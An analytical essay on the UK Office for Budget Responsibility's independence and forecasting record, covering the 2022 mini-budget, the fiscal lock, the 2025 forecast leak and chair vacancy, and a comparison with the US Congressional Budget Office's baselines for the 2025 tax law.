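When Hughes and his colleague Tom Josephs appeared before the Lords' Economic Affairs Committee on 23 January 2024, the government had published detailed spending plans only up to March 2025. After that, Hughes said, the OBR had just two numbers, one for day-to-day spending and one for investment, and together they implied that spending on public services would fall as a share of GDP. Some people had called the plans a work of fiction. Hughes called this generous, because "someone has bothered to write a work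 of fiction", whereas the government had not even written down its departmental plans.

The next day the Treasury's top civil servant denied the accusation, as City AM's *Treasury spat intensifies as mandarins hit back at watchdog 'fiction' smear* reported. The plans were no clearer after the March Budget. Hughes told MPs that the lack of detail made it difficult to forecast the public finances accurately, as The Independent's *'We don't know' how Chancellor will make budget spending plan add up* reported.

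Few official forecasters criticise their own government's figures so bluntly in public, and Hughes stayed in his post for almost two more years. He also stayed within the Charter, because he said that the plans had no detail, not that the government should spend more. But he could only make the criticism alongside the forecast, and the official borrowing figure was still calculated from the plans he had ridiculed.

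### The right to disbelieve a spending plan

The OBR also sometimes lacked information about spending much nearer in time. In 2024 it reviewed spending pressures that the Treasury had not disclosed to it. Spending pressures are costs that threaten to push a department over its limit, such as a pay rise larger than it budgeted for. Hughes told the Treasury Committee that the OBR had examined whether the Treasury was sharing enough information about these risks and whether it had fully explained and justified its spending plans.

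The OBR's legal right to government information had not been enough, because officials can only ask for a document if they know or suspect that it exists. The Charter now requires the Treasury to volunteer the information. Before each forecast, and regularly in between, the Treasury must tell the OBR about all relevant pressures on departmental budgets and on the reserve, the central fund for unexpected costs. It must also explain whether new announcements with a material effect on spending come with extra money or have to fit within existing budgets. This protects the OBR better than a right of access alone, but it still depends on Treasury officials recognising what is relevant and passing it on.

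The OBR can now also use such information to depart from the government's figures. Hughes described this as an explicit legal right "not to believe" departmental spending plans and to substitute a more realistic estimate. The Charter's wording is narrower. It allows the OBR to judge whether departments will spend more or less than their limits, but still requires it to pay due regard to government policy, "including its assumptions for spending beyond the Spending Review".

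This matters because the largest errors have been in the fourth and fifth years of the forecast, often after the period covered by a spending review. HM Treasury has committed in the Charter to hold a review every two years and to set departmental limits for at least three years each time, so the final years may still contain only totals. The OBR can clearly add the cost of a pay rise that health officials have already agreed to and cannot afford next year, but it is less clear how far it may depart from an implausibly low total that the Treasury has assumed for year five.

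Richard Hughes and Robert Chote, who have both chaired the OBR, disagree about how far it should forecast departmental spending itself. Hughes expects forecasts to improve now that the office can take its own view of this spending. Chote accepts that the OBR should forecast spending in the near future, since ministers have already made most of the decisions, but he regards the totals for years four and five as a policy choice. In his view, a later government that increases those totals has changed the policy, and the original forecast correctly described what would have happened otherwise. He warned MPs that predicting what governments will decide would draw the OBR into politics.

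Chote's distinction is clear when a government intends to keep to its plans and later changes its mind. It is less persuasive when ministers have not decided how to deliver the plans. The spending total is then closer to an assumption chosen to make the forecast add up, and treating it as a policy credits the government with cuts it has yet to design.

### Warnings about the next fifty years

The stated-policy rule is looser in the OBR's annual report on fiscal risks and sustainability, which sometimes includes fifty-year projections. Governments have no detailed policy for the 2060s, so where ministers have not set a long-term policy, the Charter lets the OBR make its own assumptions, provided it explains them. In its July 2023 report, the OBR assumed that tax revenue would stay roughly constant as a share of GDP while the population aged. Hughes told the Lords that health spending would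 then grow from 8% to 15% of GDP, and that debt would eventually exceed 300% of GDP. He described the government's policies as unsustainable in the long term.

Even these projections start from the final year of the ordinary forecast, with its fuel duty rises and low spending totals. Lord Turnbull, a member of the Lords committee, objected that if the starting point is implausible, the projection does not mean much. Josephs replied that the OBR had tested this. In one scenario it raised departmental spending at the starting point by 1.5% of GDP, the average amount governments had recently added to their provisional totals before allocating money in a spending review. Debt then began to accelerate about ten years earlier, and by the end of the projection it was about 75% of GDP higher.

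This is as close as the OBR comes to telling readers that the spending plans are probably wrong and how much that matters. But it appears in a long report on the distant future. Hughes told the Treasury Committee that the government's formal response to these reports had shrunk from more than 100 pages to a "cursory" 10 to 20. The Charter gives the Treasury a year to reply. Parliament does not debate the report, and the committee holds one hearing on it each year.

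The length of a reply is a poor measure of its quality, and Hughes had an obvious interest in getting more attention for his office's work. But he also said that he had spent much of his time as chair watching problems arrive that earlier risk reports had identified and governments had not acted on. The Budget forecast gets attention because a chancellor has to announce taxes and spending on the same day. Ministers can ignore a much more serious finding in the risk report with few immediate consequences, because that report doesn't require anyone to make a decision.

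### How accurate has the OBR been?

The OBR's forecasting record is hard to interpret because governments change the plans on which its forecasts are based. Hughes gave the Treasury Committee the results of a review he had commissioned of the OBR's forecasts from 2010 to 2023. Over the first three years of the forecast period, the forecasts were more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's earlier ones, but in years four and five they were less accurate. Among Europe's official forecasters, only Belgium's had predicted growth one year ahead more accurately. The OBR has since updated the comparison in its evaluation reports.

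Hughes attributed the errors in the later years to departmental spending, which kept exceeding plans, and to the OBR's overestimates of productivity, the amount that the economy produces from its workers and capital. If productivity grows more slowly than expected, people and companies earn less and the government collects less tax. After the financial crisis, the OBR repeatedly expected productivity growth to recover and then had to lower its forecast. Chote thought that he had presided over four such reductions. In its latest downgrade, the OBR concluded that slow growth came less from temporary shocks than from lasting changes, including weaker trade with Europe and an ageing population.

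The OBR made these productivity errors itself, as no minister told it to expect a recovery. Chote defended them by saying it was difficult to choose between relying on decades of growth at about 2% a year and relying on a few recent years of much weaker growth. Forecasters could not tell at first whether the weakness would pass. This defence is fair for the first forecast or two, but less so for the later ones. The OBR was slow to abandon the old trend, a mistake that an independent forecaster can make as easily as a finance ministry.

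Hughes also said that in recent years departmental spending had accounted for 100% of the error in forecast borrowing four and five years ahead. This is a net figure, so it does not show that the productivity errors were harmless. In Hughes's account, the other errors in revenue and spending roughly offset one another. Suppose departments spend £30bn more than planned, unexpectedly weak productivity reduces tax revenue by £20bn, and unexpectedly high inflation raises revenue by £20bn. Borrowing is then £30bn higher than forecast, and departmental spending accounts for the whole error, even though the OBR also made two £20bn errors in forecasting revenue.

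Chote called the tendency to underestimate borrowing "a feature and not a bug", because Parliament told the OBR to work from current policy and governments then raised their spending. By that standard, a fair test would compare a five-year forecast with what would have happened if ministers had kept to their plans. Nobody can observe that outcome, so researchers can only estimate how much of an error is the forecaster's fault. The distinction doesn't help a citizen or a lender who wants to know how much the government will borrow, since the forecast was too optimistic either way.

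The comparison with the Treasury is also uneven. Hughes, who worked there in the 2000s, recalled that growth was easy to forecast then because it hardly changed. The OBR has since faced the aftermath of the financial crisis, a pandemic and an energy crisis, so it may have made larger errors in the later years even if it forecast as well as the Treasury did, or better. But without an adjustment for the size of the shocks, its record does not show that an independent office forecasts the medium term more accurately than a ministry.

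Chote never expected the OBR to be much better at forecasting growth, because all forecasters rely on much the same public data. He thought the Treasury's optimism had been worst in less visible judgements, particularly its forecasts of corporation tax from banks and other financial companies, which were persistently too high. Similarly, in the eurozone, most of the gap between official and private forecasts came from the budget figures rather than growth. An independent forecaster can remove this kind of optimism because it makes its own forecasts of tax receipts, but it can do much less about optimism in the government's own plans.

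### Does the OBR have too much power?

Some British politicians have the opposite complaint, that an unelected office constrains the government too much. At the Treasury Committee's February hearing, the MP John Glen worried that the OBR had become an "absolute arbiter" of policy instead of a commentator on it. His colleague Chris Coghlan pointed out that a £16bn downgrade from the new productivity forecast had dominated debate about the previous Budget, and called the OBR's approach "finger-in-the-air". When three officials change an assumption that nobody can test for years, the chancellor has to find billions of pounds in higher taxes or lower spending, though voters can remove only the chancellor.

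Chote rejected the phrase "finger-in-the-air", but he conceded that forecasters can bring only limited science to productivity. The better reply is that ministers decide what to do with the forecast. They may reject it, and they choose the fiscal targets. Under the Charter they can also change those targets with the approval of the House of Commons, or suspend them in an emergency.

Ministers also choose how much margin to leave for bad news. Glen put the average between 2010 and 2024 at about £25bn. Chote said that the last Conservative government had reduced the margin considerably and that Rachel Reeves, Labour's first chancellor after the 2024 election, did not rebuild it in her first Budget. By March 2026 it was £24bn, and in October Healey let it fall by £9bn without missing his main target. Cyprus Mail quoted him as telling Parliament, "That's what a buffer is for." His decision supports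 Chote's argument, since a chancellor with a larger margin could absorb a worse forecast instead of fully offsetting it.

A chancellor can reject the OBR's forecast in favour of a more convenient one, but this is hard to do because the chancellor would have to convince lenders and voters that this time the Treasury's judgement was better. This gives the OBR influence beyond its legal powers, as long as others trust its forecasts more than the government's.

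Glen also objected that a five-year forecast discourages investment with later benefits, such as infrastructure or education reform. If a project costs money now and raises growth in year eight, the forecast contains most of the cost and little of the benefit. The OBR tries to compensate by publishing longer projections for large measures. For example, after the 2024 Budget increased public investment, it estimated that each extra £1 of public investment would lead to 30p of private investment. Because the evidence was uncertain, it also tested one case in which private investment rose by £2 and another in which it fell by 50p.

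A ten-year forecast would show more of these benefits. Chote recalled that one chancellor had considered it but decided against it. He thought ministers had been reluctant to set out their taxes, welfare benefits and other policies in such detail for ten years. The Charter lets the chancellor choose the longer period at any time, so the OBR is not responsible for this limit either.

Strengthening the OBR's warnings would make the democratic objection more serious. At present a chancellor can respond to a bad forecast by changing the plans it rests on. If the OBR replaced every promise it doubted with its own prediction, ministers might announce a spending cut they fully intended to make and get no credit for it because officials doubted them. Chote would accept some misleading central forecasts to avoid this. Hughes would give the office more freedom over departmental spending, where broken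 plans have most damaged its forecasts.

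## The UK budget of September 2022 and the law that followed

The question of how far the OBR should believe ministers' plans arises only if it publishes a forecast. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, who had been chancellor for less than three weeks, announced the biggest package of tax cuts in decades without an official forecast. The law allowed this because it left the timing of OBR forecasts to the chancellor.

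### A draft forecast and a refusal

Boris Johnson resigned as prime minister in July 2022, and the OBR expected his successor to want a budget quickly. With the Treasury's agreement, the OBR started preparing on 29 July. A forecast normally takes ten weeks, but Hughes, then the OBR's chair, said the office could work faster in exceptional circumstances and had done so six times before, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury and OBR confirm emergency budget preparations began in July*.

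When Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September, the OBR had a draft forecast ready for her chancellor, dated the previous day. Hughes released it ten months later with a covering letter, *FOI Information on preparatory work for the mini budget* (2023). The draft assumed no new policies and used energy prices from late July and interest rates from mid-August. The OBR added a rougher estimate using prices from the end of August.

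| | March 2022 forecast | September draft | Draft with end-August prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin against the debt target for 2025–26 | £27.8bn | £27.2bn | £8.8bn |
| Margin against the current budget target for 2025–26 | £31.6bn | −£1.9bn | −£7.2bn |
| Interest rate on ten-year government bonds | about 1% | 2% | 3% |

Kwarteng therefore knew before he announced anything that he was likely to miss one target and had little room to spare against the other. He also knew from the note that some of the revenue in the forecast might never be collected, such as that from a 25% rise in fuel duty due the next April. The OBR offered to publish an updated forecast, including his new measures, alongside any statement that month. On 7 September the Treasury replied that Kwarteng would not commission one.

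Treasury Committee chair Mel Stride wrote to Kwarteng on 20 September to ask for a forecast. The Treasury replied that it would keep to the two forecasts a year that the law required, as Civil Service World's *Treasury refuses to publish OBR forecast alongside emergency mini-budget* reported. Three days after Stride's letter, Kwarteng delivered his Growth Plan, known as the mini-budget. He abolished the 45% top rate of income tax and cancelled planned increases in other taxes. The OBR later put the cost at £48.2bn in 2027–28.

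Investors immediately sold British government bonds and the pound. Sterling reached a record low against the dollar on 26 September, and the interest rate on 30-year bonds rose by more than a percentage point in three trading days. On 28 September the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, began buying long-dated government bonds. It bought about £19bn of them before it stopped on 14 October.

Kwarteng restored the top rate of tax on 3 October, and Truss dismissed him on 14 October. Three days later his successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the other tax cuts. The two reversals removed £27.1bn of the £48.2bn. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

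The OBR published a forecast on 17 November, after seven drafts under three prime ministers and three chancellors. It showed that the government would miss both existing targets, by £8.7bn and £11.4bn. Hunt announced tax rises and spending cuts worth £61.7bn a year by 2027–28, but he also replaced the targets with new ones for five years ahead, which the same forecast showed he would meet.

### What the missing forecast caused

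Interest rates were already rising before Kwarteng took office, as the table shows, and they rose again after Hunt undid most of the plan. Hughes noted that by July 2023 the Bank of England's main rate had reached 5% and markets expected it to peak near 6%, well above the 3.5–4.5% assumed in the September draft. The Growth Plan does not explain why borrowing became expensive in those years, but the sudden jump in the last week of September still needs an explanation.

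Pension funds made that jump much worse. Many had borrowed money to buy more government bonds than they could otherwise afford. Suppose a fund has £100m of its own, borrows £200m and buys £300m of bonds, three times its own money. If prices then fall by 20%, the bonds are worth £240m and the fund still owes £200m, so only £40m of its own money is left. To get back to the original ratio, it has to sell £120m of bonds, half its holdings. When many funds do this at the same time, prices fall further and force more sales. Eastern Eye, reporting the release of the draft in 2023, said the funds' structure had made the market collapse worse. But the funds started selling only after prices had first fallen, so their borrowing explains the size of the crisis better than its cause.

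The order of events suggests that the tax cuts mattered more to investors than the missing forecast. Kwarteng asked the OBR for a forecast on 26 September, the first working day after his statement, but bond prices kept falling until the Bank stepped in. Interest rates fell so much after Hunt's reversal that the OBR based the rates in its next draft on only four days of market prices to capture the change. This evidence is inconclusive because the forecast Kwarteng commissioned was due two months later, too late to reassure anyone that week, and investors may have welcomed a new chancellor as much as his policies.

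The refusal may still have done harm, because it left investors to guess how much the government would borrow and suggested that ministers had something to hide. But publishing an honest forecast might have started the same sell-off on the same day. The draft already showed a missed target before any tax cuts, and the yearly cost of the plan was several times the remaining margin on debt.

The stronger argument for publication is that it might have led Kwarteng to announce a smaller plan. He had already read discouraging figures in private and gone ahead, but he would have found it harder to present the plan to Parliament alongside an official document showing that it broke his own rules.

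### Complete discretion, except over the date

The law let the OBR decide how to make its forecasts but left their timing to the chancellor. Kwarteng planned one forecast for the autumn and another for the spring. In a letter to Stride, HM Treasury's *Growth Plan and OBR forecast* (2022), he pointed out that these would meet the requirement for two in a financial year. No rule required a forecast to accompany a large change in taxes.

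This gave him an easier choice than rejecting the official forecast in public, because there were no published figures for him to disagree with.

The OBR also kept the draft secret itself, refusing a freedom of information request for it under an exemption that protects frank advice and discussion within government. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the UK's freedom of information law, overruled the refusal in July 2023 (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2023). The OBR had a reason to be cautious, since chancellors might stop discussing unfinished plans with a forecaster that later publishes what it told them. But by the time the public could read the draft, two newer OBR forecasts had made it irrelevant.

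Soon after the crisis, Hughes told MPs that there was a strong argument for changing the law to require an up-to-date OBR forecast with any non-emergency budget (Dunton, *OBR head makes case for rule change after disastrous mini-budget*, 2022).

### How the fiscal lock works

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and passed the Budget Responsibility Act that September. It added a procedure called the fiscal lock to the 2011 Act, and HM Treasury fills in the details through the Charter for Budget Responsibility:

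1. The government announces to Parliament a tax or spending measure that no OBR forecast has included.
2. The OBR decides whether the measure is "fiscally significant". The threshold is a direct cost or saving of at least 1% of GDP in any year of the forecast, which is currently around £30bn.
3. The OBR checks for an exemption. A measure is exempt if it responds to an emergency and the government intends to end it within two years. The Treasury must explain why it considers the situation an emergency, and the OBR may go ahead anyway if it reasonably disagrees.
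4. If there is no exemption, the OBR must notify the Treasury Committee and prepare a report that costs each measure. It may produce a full forecast but does not have to. It sets the date itself after consulting the chancellor.

The threshold applies to costs and savings separately, and several measures can count together if the last forecast included none of them. The table applies these rules to imaginary packages, assuming a threshold of £30bn in the year shown.

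| Package announced without a forecast | Yearly costs | Yearly savings | Does the lock apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent income tax cut | £35bn | 0 | Yes |
| Income tax cut paid for by a new sales tax | £35bn | £35bn | Yes, although borrowing does not change |
| Tax cut in May and another in July, with no forecast between them | £20bn + £15bn | 0 | Yes |
| Tax cut partly paid for by another tax | £25bn | £20bn | No, because neither side reaches £30bn |
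| Energy subsidy lasting 18 months during a war | £60bn | 0 | No, unless the OBR disputes the emergency |

The Growth Plan would have met the test because its cost in 2027–28 was about 1.7% of that year's expected GDP and Kwarteng intended the tax cuts to be permanent. The energy support that Truss had announced two weeks earlier would probably have been exempt, since it was temporary and responded to a sharp rise in gas prices.

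But a report under the lock would probably have come too late to prevent the crisis. The OBR's first forecast to include the Growth Plan reached Kwarteng on 7 October, two weeks after his statement and nine days after the Bank of England stepped in. A report limited to the cost of each measure might take less time, but the lock does not require the government to wait for it. The lock is more useful as a deterrent, because a chancellor who knows that the OBR will publish the cost anyway gains much less by refusing to ask for it in advance.

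A determined government could avoid the lock by keeping a package just below 1% of GDP, or by announcing it outside Parliament and delaying the formal statement. The rules also exclude departmental spending paid for from existing budgets, even if those budgets look unrealistic. Falsely claiming an emergency is riskier because the OBR can challenge the claim.

The threshold is also high compared with the margins that chancellors leave themselves. In October 2026 the government expected to meet its main target with £15bn to spare. It could have announced a permanent tax cut costing almost twice that amount without triggering the lock, even though the cut would have broken its own rule.

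A government with a majority can repeal the whole procedure. The Treasury can also change the definition of a fiscally significant measure by amending the Charter, provided that it publishes a draft at least 28 days before laying the new version before Parliament. The wait gives critics time to object and prevents a new chancellor from changing the definition on the morning of a budget. If the rule had applied when Kwarteng took office, he could not have changed the definition before 23 September.

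### A correction, a leak and a resignation

In autumn 2025, the OBR and the Treasury clashed over an unpublished OBR forecast. Weeks of press reports suggested that lower expected productivity had left the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, with a large gap to fill in her November Budget. On 28 November, two days after the Budget, Hughes sent the Treasury Committee a letter setting out what the OBR had told Reeves in each round of forecasting. By 31 October, before counting any new measures, the OBR had expected her to meet her main target with about £4bn to spare. Higher forecast wages and prices had raised enough tax revenue to offset the productivity downgrade.

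She could still have had reason to raise taxes, because the £4bn margin was tiny and she wanted a larger one as well as money for new spending. But the OBR used its independence to give the public the actual figures without waiting for the Treasury to correct the impression. The correction came too late to inform the debate before the Budget. The Resolution Foundation's *The OBR 15 years on* (2026) proposes that the OBR publish a forecast that excludes new measures before each Budget, so that everyone has the same information and less to speculate about.

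Torsten Bell, a Treasury minister, drew a different lesson. He told the Treasury Committee in June 2026 that detailed forecast timetables had probably encouraged speculation, and that the OBR had been right not to publish one for its spring forecast. In October 2022 the OBR's own non-executive members had recommended publishing a timetable because of the intense interest in the forecast. The public loses little if the dates are withheld, since they reveal nothing about the figures. It is harder to justify keeping the figures private while others are already describing them to newspapers.

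The OBR made a different kind of mistake on Budget day. On 26 November 2025, outsiders obtained its forecast before Reeves began her speech, because the OBR had already put the document on its website at an address that people could guess. Anyone who found it could trade on the contents before Parliament heard them. The office's non-executive members urgently reviewed the incident, with technical advice from Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Hughes resigned on 1 December.

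The security failure was serious, and a chair could reasonably resign over it without any pressure from ministers. It is natural to wonder whether he was being punished for his letter about the forecast rounds, which he had sent only three days earlier, but the failure happened before he sent it. In November 2026 the chancellor appointed Martin and the banker Jayne Almond as non-executive members, according to ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026). The OBR nominates these members, and part of their job is to assess whether the office has had complete discretion in its work. Adding a security expert to that board is a sensible response to an administrative failure.

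### Seven months without a chair

The resignation mattered more for independence than the leak did, because the government then had to fill the post. The Treasury did not open recruitment until 20 February 2026, almost three months later. In explanation, Bell told the Treasury Committee that no chair had resigned before and that the process had since followed its normal course. In June, Reeves nominated Jonathan Haskel, an economist and former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee. MPs questioned him on 15 July and consented to his appointment the next day.

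John Grady, a member of the committee, argued that the OBR was not properly constituted in the meantime, because the 2011 Act requires it to consist of a chair and others. Steve Farrington, a Treasury official, replied that the Act also allows the OBR's forecasting committee to continue with a vacancy. Its two remaining members, David Miles and Tom Josephs, had already produced the March forecast. Farrington's reading is more practical, since otherwise a chair could stop all official forecasts by resigning. But it means a government faces no immediate legal consequence if it leaves the post empty.

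Delay weakens the committee's veto as well. The committee had previously recommended that the chancellor nominate someone at least four and a half months before the current member leaves, to leave time to find another candidate if MPs refused the first. No one could have met that deadline after a sudden resignation, but the Treasury controlled how long it took to choose a candidate, and it gave MPs only three weeks' notice before the hearing. Beyond the Vote's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026), a summary on a website about parliamentary business, quotes a report in which the MPs complained that the Treasury "cannot take a leisurely approach to such nominations" and then expect them to hurry.

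If the committee had rejected Haskel in July, the OBR would probably have prepared the autumn Budget forecast without a chair. MPs were satisfied with his competence and independence, but they might have accepted a candidate they doubted rather than leave the post empty. The delay was most likely due to slow recruitment, but a hostile government could delay an appointment on purpose to put the same pressure on MPs.

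### One verdict a year

The OBR's formal duties also changed while the post was vacant. Under the original 2011 Act, it judged with every forecast whether the government was on course to meet its main target. The Treasury Committee notes that the OBR now has to do this only once a year, although it still produces two forecasts. The change is meant to allow a single main budget each year, without a rush to find savings in spring because a forecast has moved by a few billion pounds.

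This removes one occasion for a warning that the government will miss its target, but it does not hide the figures behind such a warning. In March 2026 readers could still see the size of the margin. The change would matter more if a spring forecast showed a clear miss, because ministers could then say that the OBR had reached no verdict, and critics would have to calculate the shortfall themselves.

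The Treasury Committee's inquiry, *The OBR: 15 years on*, reported on 23 September 2026. MPs had taken evidence at four hearings. During that period Louise Haigh, a former Labour minister, called the OBR an "unelected institution dictating the limits of government ambition". The committee rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence. It recommended an additional ten-year forecast that would not affect the fiscal rules, and asked the government to find time for Parliament to debate the OBR's long-term risk report. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, blamed chancellors' thin margins for making each forecast so important, and asked the new chancellor to defend the OBR clearly and regularly (Treasury Committee).

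That chancellor was John Healey, who took office in July 2026 in Andy Burnham's government. Like Kwarteng, he arrived after a change of prime minister without a general election and a rise in energy prices caused by a war, and the OBR gave him an assessment of the public finances as he took office. Kwarteng had announced his plan 17 days after taking office, whereas Healey waited a hundred days after receiving the assessment and published a full forecast with his Budget. It is impossible to tell how much the fiscal lock influenced him, because the memory of 2022 would have discouraged most chancellors from doing as Kwarteng did anyway.

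The OBR's £15bn estimate of Healey's margin was also close to private ones. Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026) reported that Capital Economics had expected £16bn, and that the accounting firm KPMG had estimated in September that it could be as low as £12bn. But Healey put off his plans for meeting a large defence commitment until a spending review the following year. *OBR* (Brusnahan, 2026) reported that the OBR told the Treasury Committee on 4 November that much of the Budget lacked the detail needed to assess it accurately. The fiscal lock gives the OBR no remedy for this, because it applies to measures that ministers announce without a forecast, not to promises too vague to cost.

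## The US Congressional Budget Office and the Dutch planning bureau

A budget office can avoid the problem of vague promises by costing only measures specified in detail. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which serves the US Congress, works from the wording of bills. The Dutch planning bureau, the CPB, makes parties spell out their election promises before costing them. Both may also compare policies, which British law forbids the OBR to do.

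### A forecaster for the legislature

Congress set up the CBO under the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974 to avoid relying on the president's officials for figures about the president's budget. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director, told the Treasury Committee in May 2026 that the CBO makes its own forecasts of the economy, revenue and spending. The president's budget office publishes rival forecasts, and neither set is official in the British sense. The CBO has about 275 staff, according to its *Organization and Staffing*, and by Elmendorf's count that is more than five times as many as the OBR has.

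The Act requires the CBO to estimate the cost of every bill that a House or Senate committee approves, before the full chamber votes on it. Elmendorf said that Congress occasionally moves too fast for this, but that the CBO nearly always produces an estimate. A majority therefore cannot hide a bill's cost by declining to request an estimate, as Kwarteng did for his Growth Plan. The CBO has less freedom over taxes, because by law the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, another congressional office, produces the official revenue estimates.

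The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the majority party's longest-serving senator, jointly appoint the CBO's director for a renewable four-year term. By law they must ignore party affiliation and first consider recommendations from the two chambers' budget committees. The committees informally take turns proposing a name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*. Either chamber can remove a director by resolution. The president has no role in appointing or removing the director, so Donald Trump could not have dismissed the CBO's director as he dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025.

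Elmendorf also kept his distance from the executive. His analysts discussed data and technical questions with civil servants in the Treasury and the president's budget office, but he never spoke to the head of that office or to any other political appointee. The CBO can work this way because it has its own tax forecasters. About ten people work at least part of the time on the basic revenue forecast, and a larger group works on changes in policy. The OBR gets much of this work from the departments whose plans it checks.

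### Current law as a baseline

The CBO measures the cost of a bill against a baseline, but it does not choose the baseline's main assumption. The 1974 Act and a 1985 deficit control law require it to assume, with some exceptions, that current law stays as it is. If a tax cut expires in December, the CBO must assume that taxes go up in January, even if everyone expects Congress to extend the cut. Its baseline can therefore be too optimistic for the same reason as the OBR's fuel duty forecast.

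The CBO has more ways to tell readers so. It can estimate what would happen if Congress extended expiring measures, and it publishes lists of policy options with their likely budget effects. It also answers questions from the minority party. In May 2025 Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, asked whether a Republican tax and spending bill could trigger automatic spending cuts under an older budget law. The CBO's director replied on the day the office sent Congress its estimate of the bill (Swagel (2025), in *Potential Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of a Bill to Provide Reconciliation*).

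### One law with two prices

That bill became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed on 4 July 2025. Its main purpose was to extend the 2017 tax cuts, many of which were about to expire. It also added new tax cuts and reduced spending, especially on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

In its final estimate, the CBO expected the law to reduce revenue by $4.5 trillion and spending by $1.1 trillion through 2034, which would add $3.4 trillion to deficits (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tax Law to Add $3.4 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025)). But the CBO also measured the law against a "current policy" baseline, which assumed the 2017 tax cuts would continue. By that measure, the law would reduce deficits by $366 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

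Both figures can be right. Suppose income tax would normally raise $120 billion a year, but a temporary cut that expires next year has reduced this to $100 billion. A new bill makes the cut permanent and reduces spending by $2 billion a year.

- Under current law, revenue would go back up to $120 billion. The bill keeps it at $100 billion, which costs $20 billion, and saves $2 billion on spending. The deficit rises by $18 billion.
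- Under current policy, the baseline already has revenue at $100 billion. Extending the cut costs nothing, so the bill's only effect is to reduce the deficit by $2 billion.

The government collects the same taxes and borrows the same amount in both cases.

The actual figures differ for the same reason. The Democrats on the House Budget Committee published the CBO's estimates for each part of the law in *CBO Confirms the Republicans' Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit*. The page attacks the law, but the estimates are the CBO's own. In the table, a plus sign means larger deficits. The middle row and the last column are calculated from the other figures.

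| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034, $ billion | Against current law | Against current policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance title, which contains the tax cuts | +3,568 | −194 | 3,762 |
| All other titles | −185 | −186 | 1 |
| Whole law | +3,383 | −380 | 3,763 |

The current-policy total is $14 billion larger than the one in the press, a small difference compared with the gap of almost $3.8 trillion between the two baselines' estimates. Nearly all of that gap is in the Finance title, and is the cost of extending tax cuts that end under one baseline and continue under the other.

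### Why the Senate wanted the second price

The Republicans used a procedure called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority, without the 60 votes otherwise needed to end debate. Under this procedure, the bill's Finance title could add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years, and under a Senate restriction called the Byrd rule it could not add to them after 2034. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chair of the Senate Budget Committee, adopted the current-policy baseline for checking the bill against these limits.

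On 28 June 2025 the CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, wrote to Graham that the Finance title met both conditions on this baseline (The Hill's *CBO says tax piece of GOP megabill could violate Senate Byrd Rule*). The next day he assessed the same conditions against current law for Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat. He estimated that the title would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over ten years and continue to increase them afterwards, so it failed both conditions (Swagel 2025, *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*).

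The CBO also published full estimates of the Senate bill on both baselines that weekend. They showed that the bill would save $507.6 billion against current policy and cost nearly $3.3 trillion against current law, as Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reported. The Senate passed the bill two days later. Graham's choice of baseline had helped the bill through the Senate's procedure, but senators and the public could still see the larger figure before the vote.

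The current-policy baseline is reasonable as a forecast, because few people expected Congress to let all the tax cuts lapse. The 1985 law is also inconsistent. It generally requires the CBO to assume that large benefit programmes will continue after their legal authority runs out, but that temporary tax cuts will end on schedule.

It is much less reasonable as a way to price the bill. In 2017 Congress counted the cost of the temporary cuts only until they expired. If it then treats their extension as free, the cost of the later years never appears in any estimate. British governments do something similar when they extend a temporary fuel duty cut one year at a time. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, described the Senate's figure more accurately in *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*, saying that the bill would add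 about $500 billion less to deficits than extending all the expiring cuts would.

The new law created temporary tax cuts of its own, so even the $3.4 trillion may be too low. The CBO estimated that making ten of the law's temporary provisions permanent would add $858 billion, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. The total would then be $5 trillion, apparently including interest.

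### Attacks on the numbers

Trump's Council of Economic Advisers was much more optimistic than the CBO. It calculated that the bill and the rest of his programme would reduce deficits by $8.87 trillion, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. But this figure used the current-policy baseline and included the effects of his other policies, so it did not contradict the CBO's estimate of the bill alone.

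The two sides did disagree about growth. House rules require the CBO to estimate the economic effects of very large bills. For the version the House passed in May 2025, it estimated that these effects would reduce the deficit before interest by only $85 billion over ten years, compared with a direct cost of $2.4 trillion (beSpacific's *H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act*). Elmendorf told the British MPs that the administration had predicted a huge effect on growth, while at least three outside organisations' estimates were close to the CBO's. The CBO and these organisations could all be wrong in the same way, since economists tend to use similar models, but their agreement makes it hard to argue that the CBO chose its figure for political reasons.

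Critics have a better case about the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's 2022 climate and health law. The CBO first estimated that it would reduce deficits by about $58 billion. By 2024, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, it had revised this to an increase of $428 billion. The mistake favoured a Democratic president, but it was not necessarily partisan. Much of the law's cost came from tax credits without an overall limit, so the total depended on how many people and companies claimed them, which is hard to predict under any president.

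The CBO regularly compares its past projections with what happened and publishes the results, so anyone can check them for consistent bias. In February 2026 it also published the methods behind its analysis of the 2025 law, including a discussion of the estimates' uncertainty (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). But these records are less useful for judging the cost of a tax cut, because nobody can observe how much revenue the government would have collected without it.

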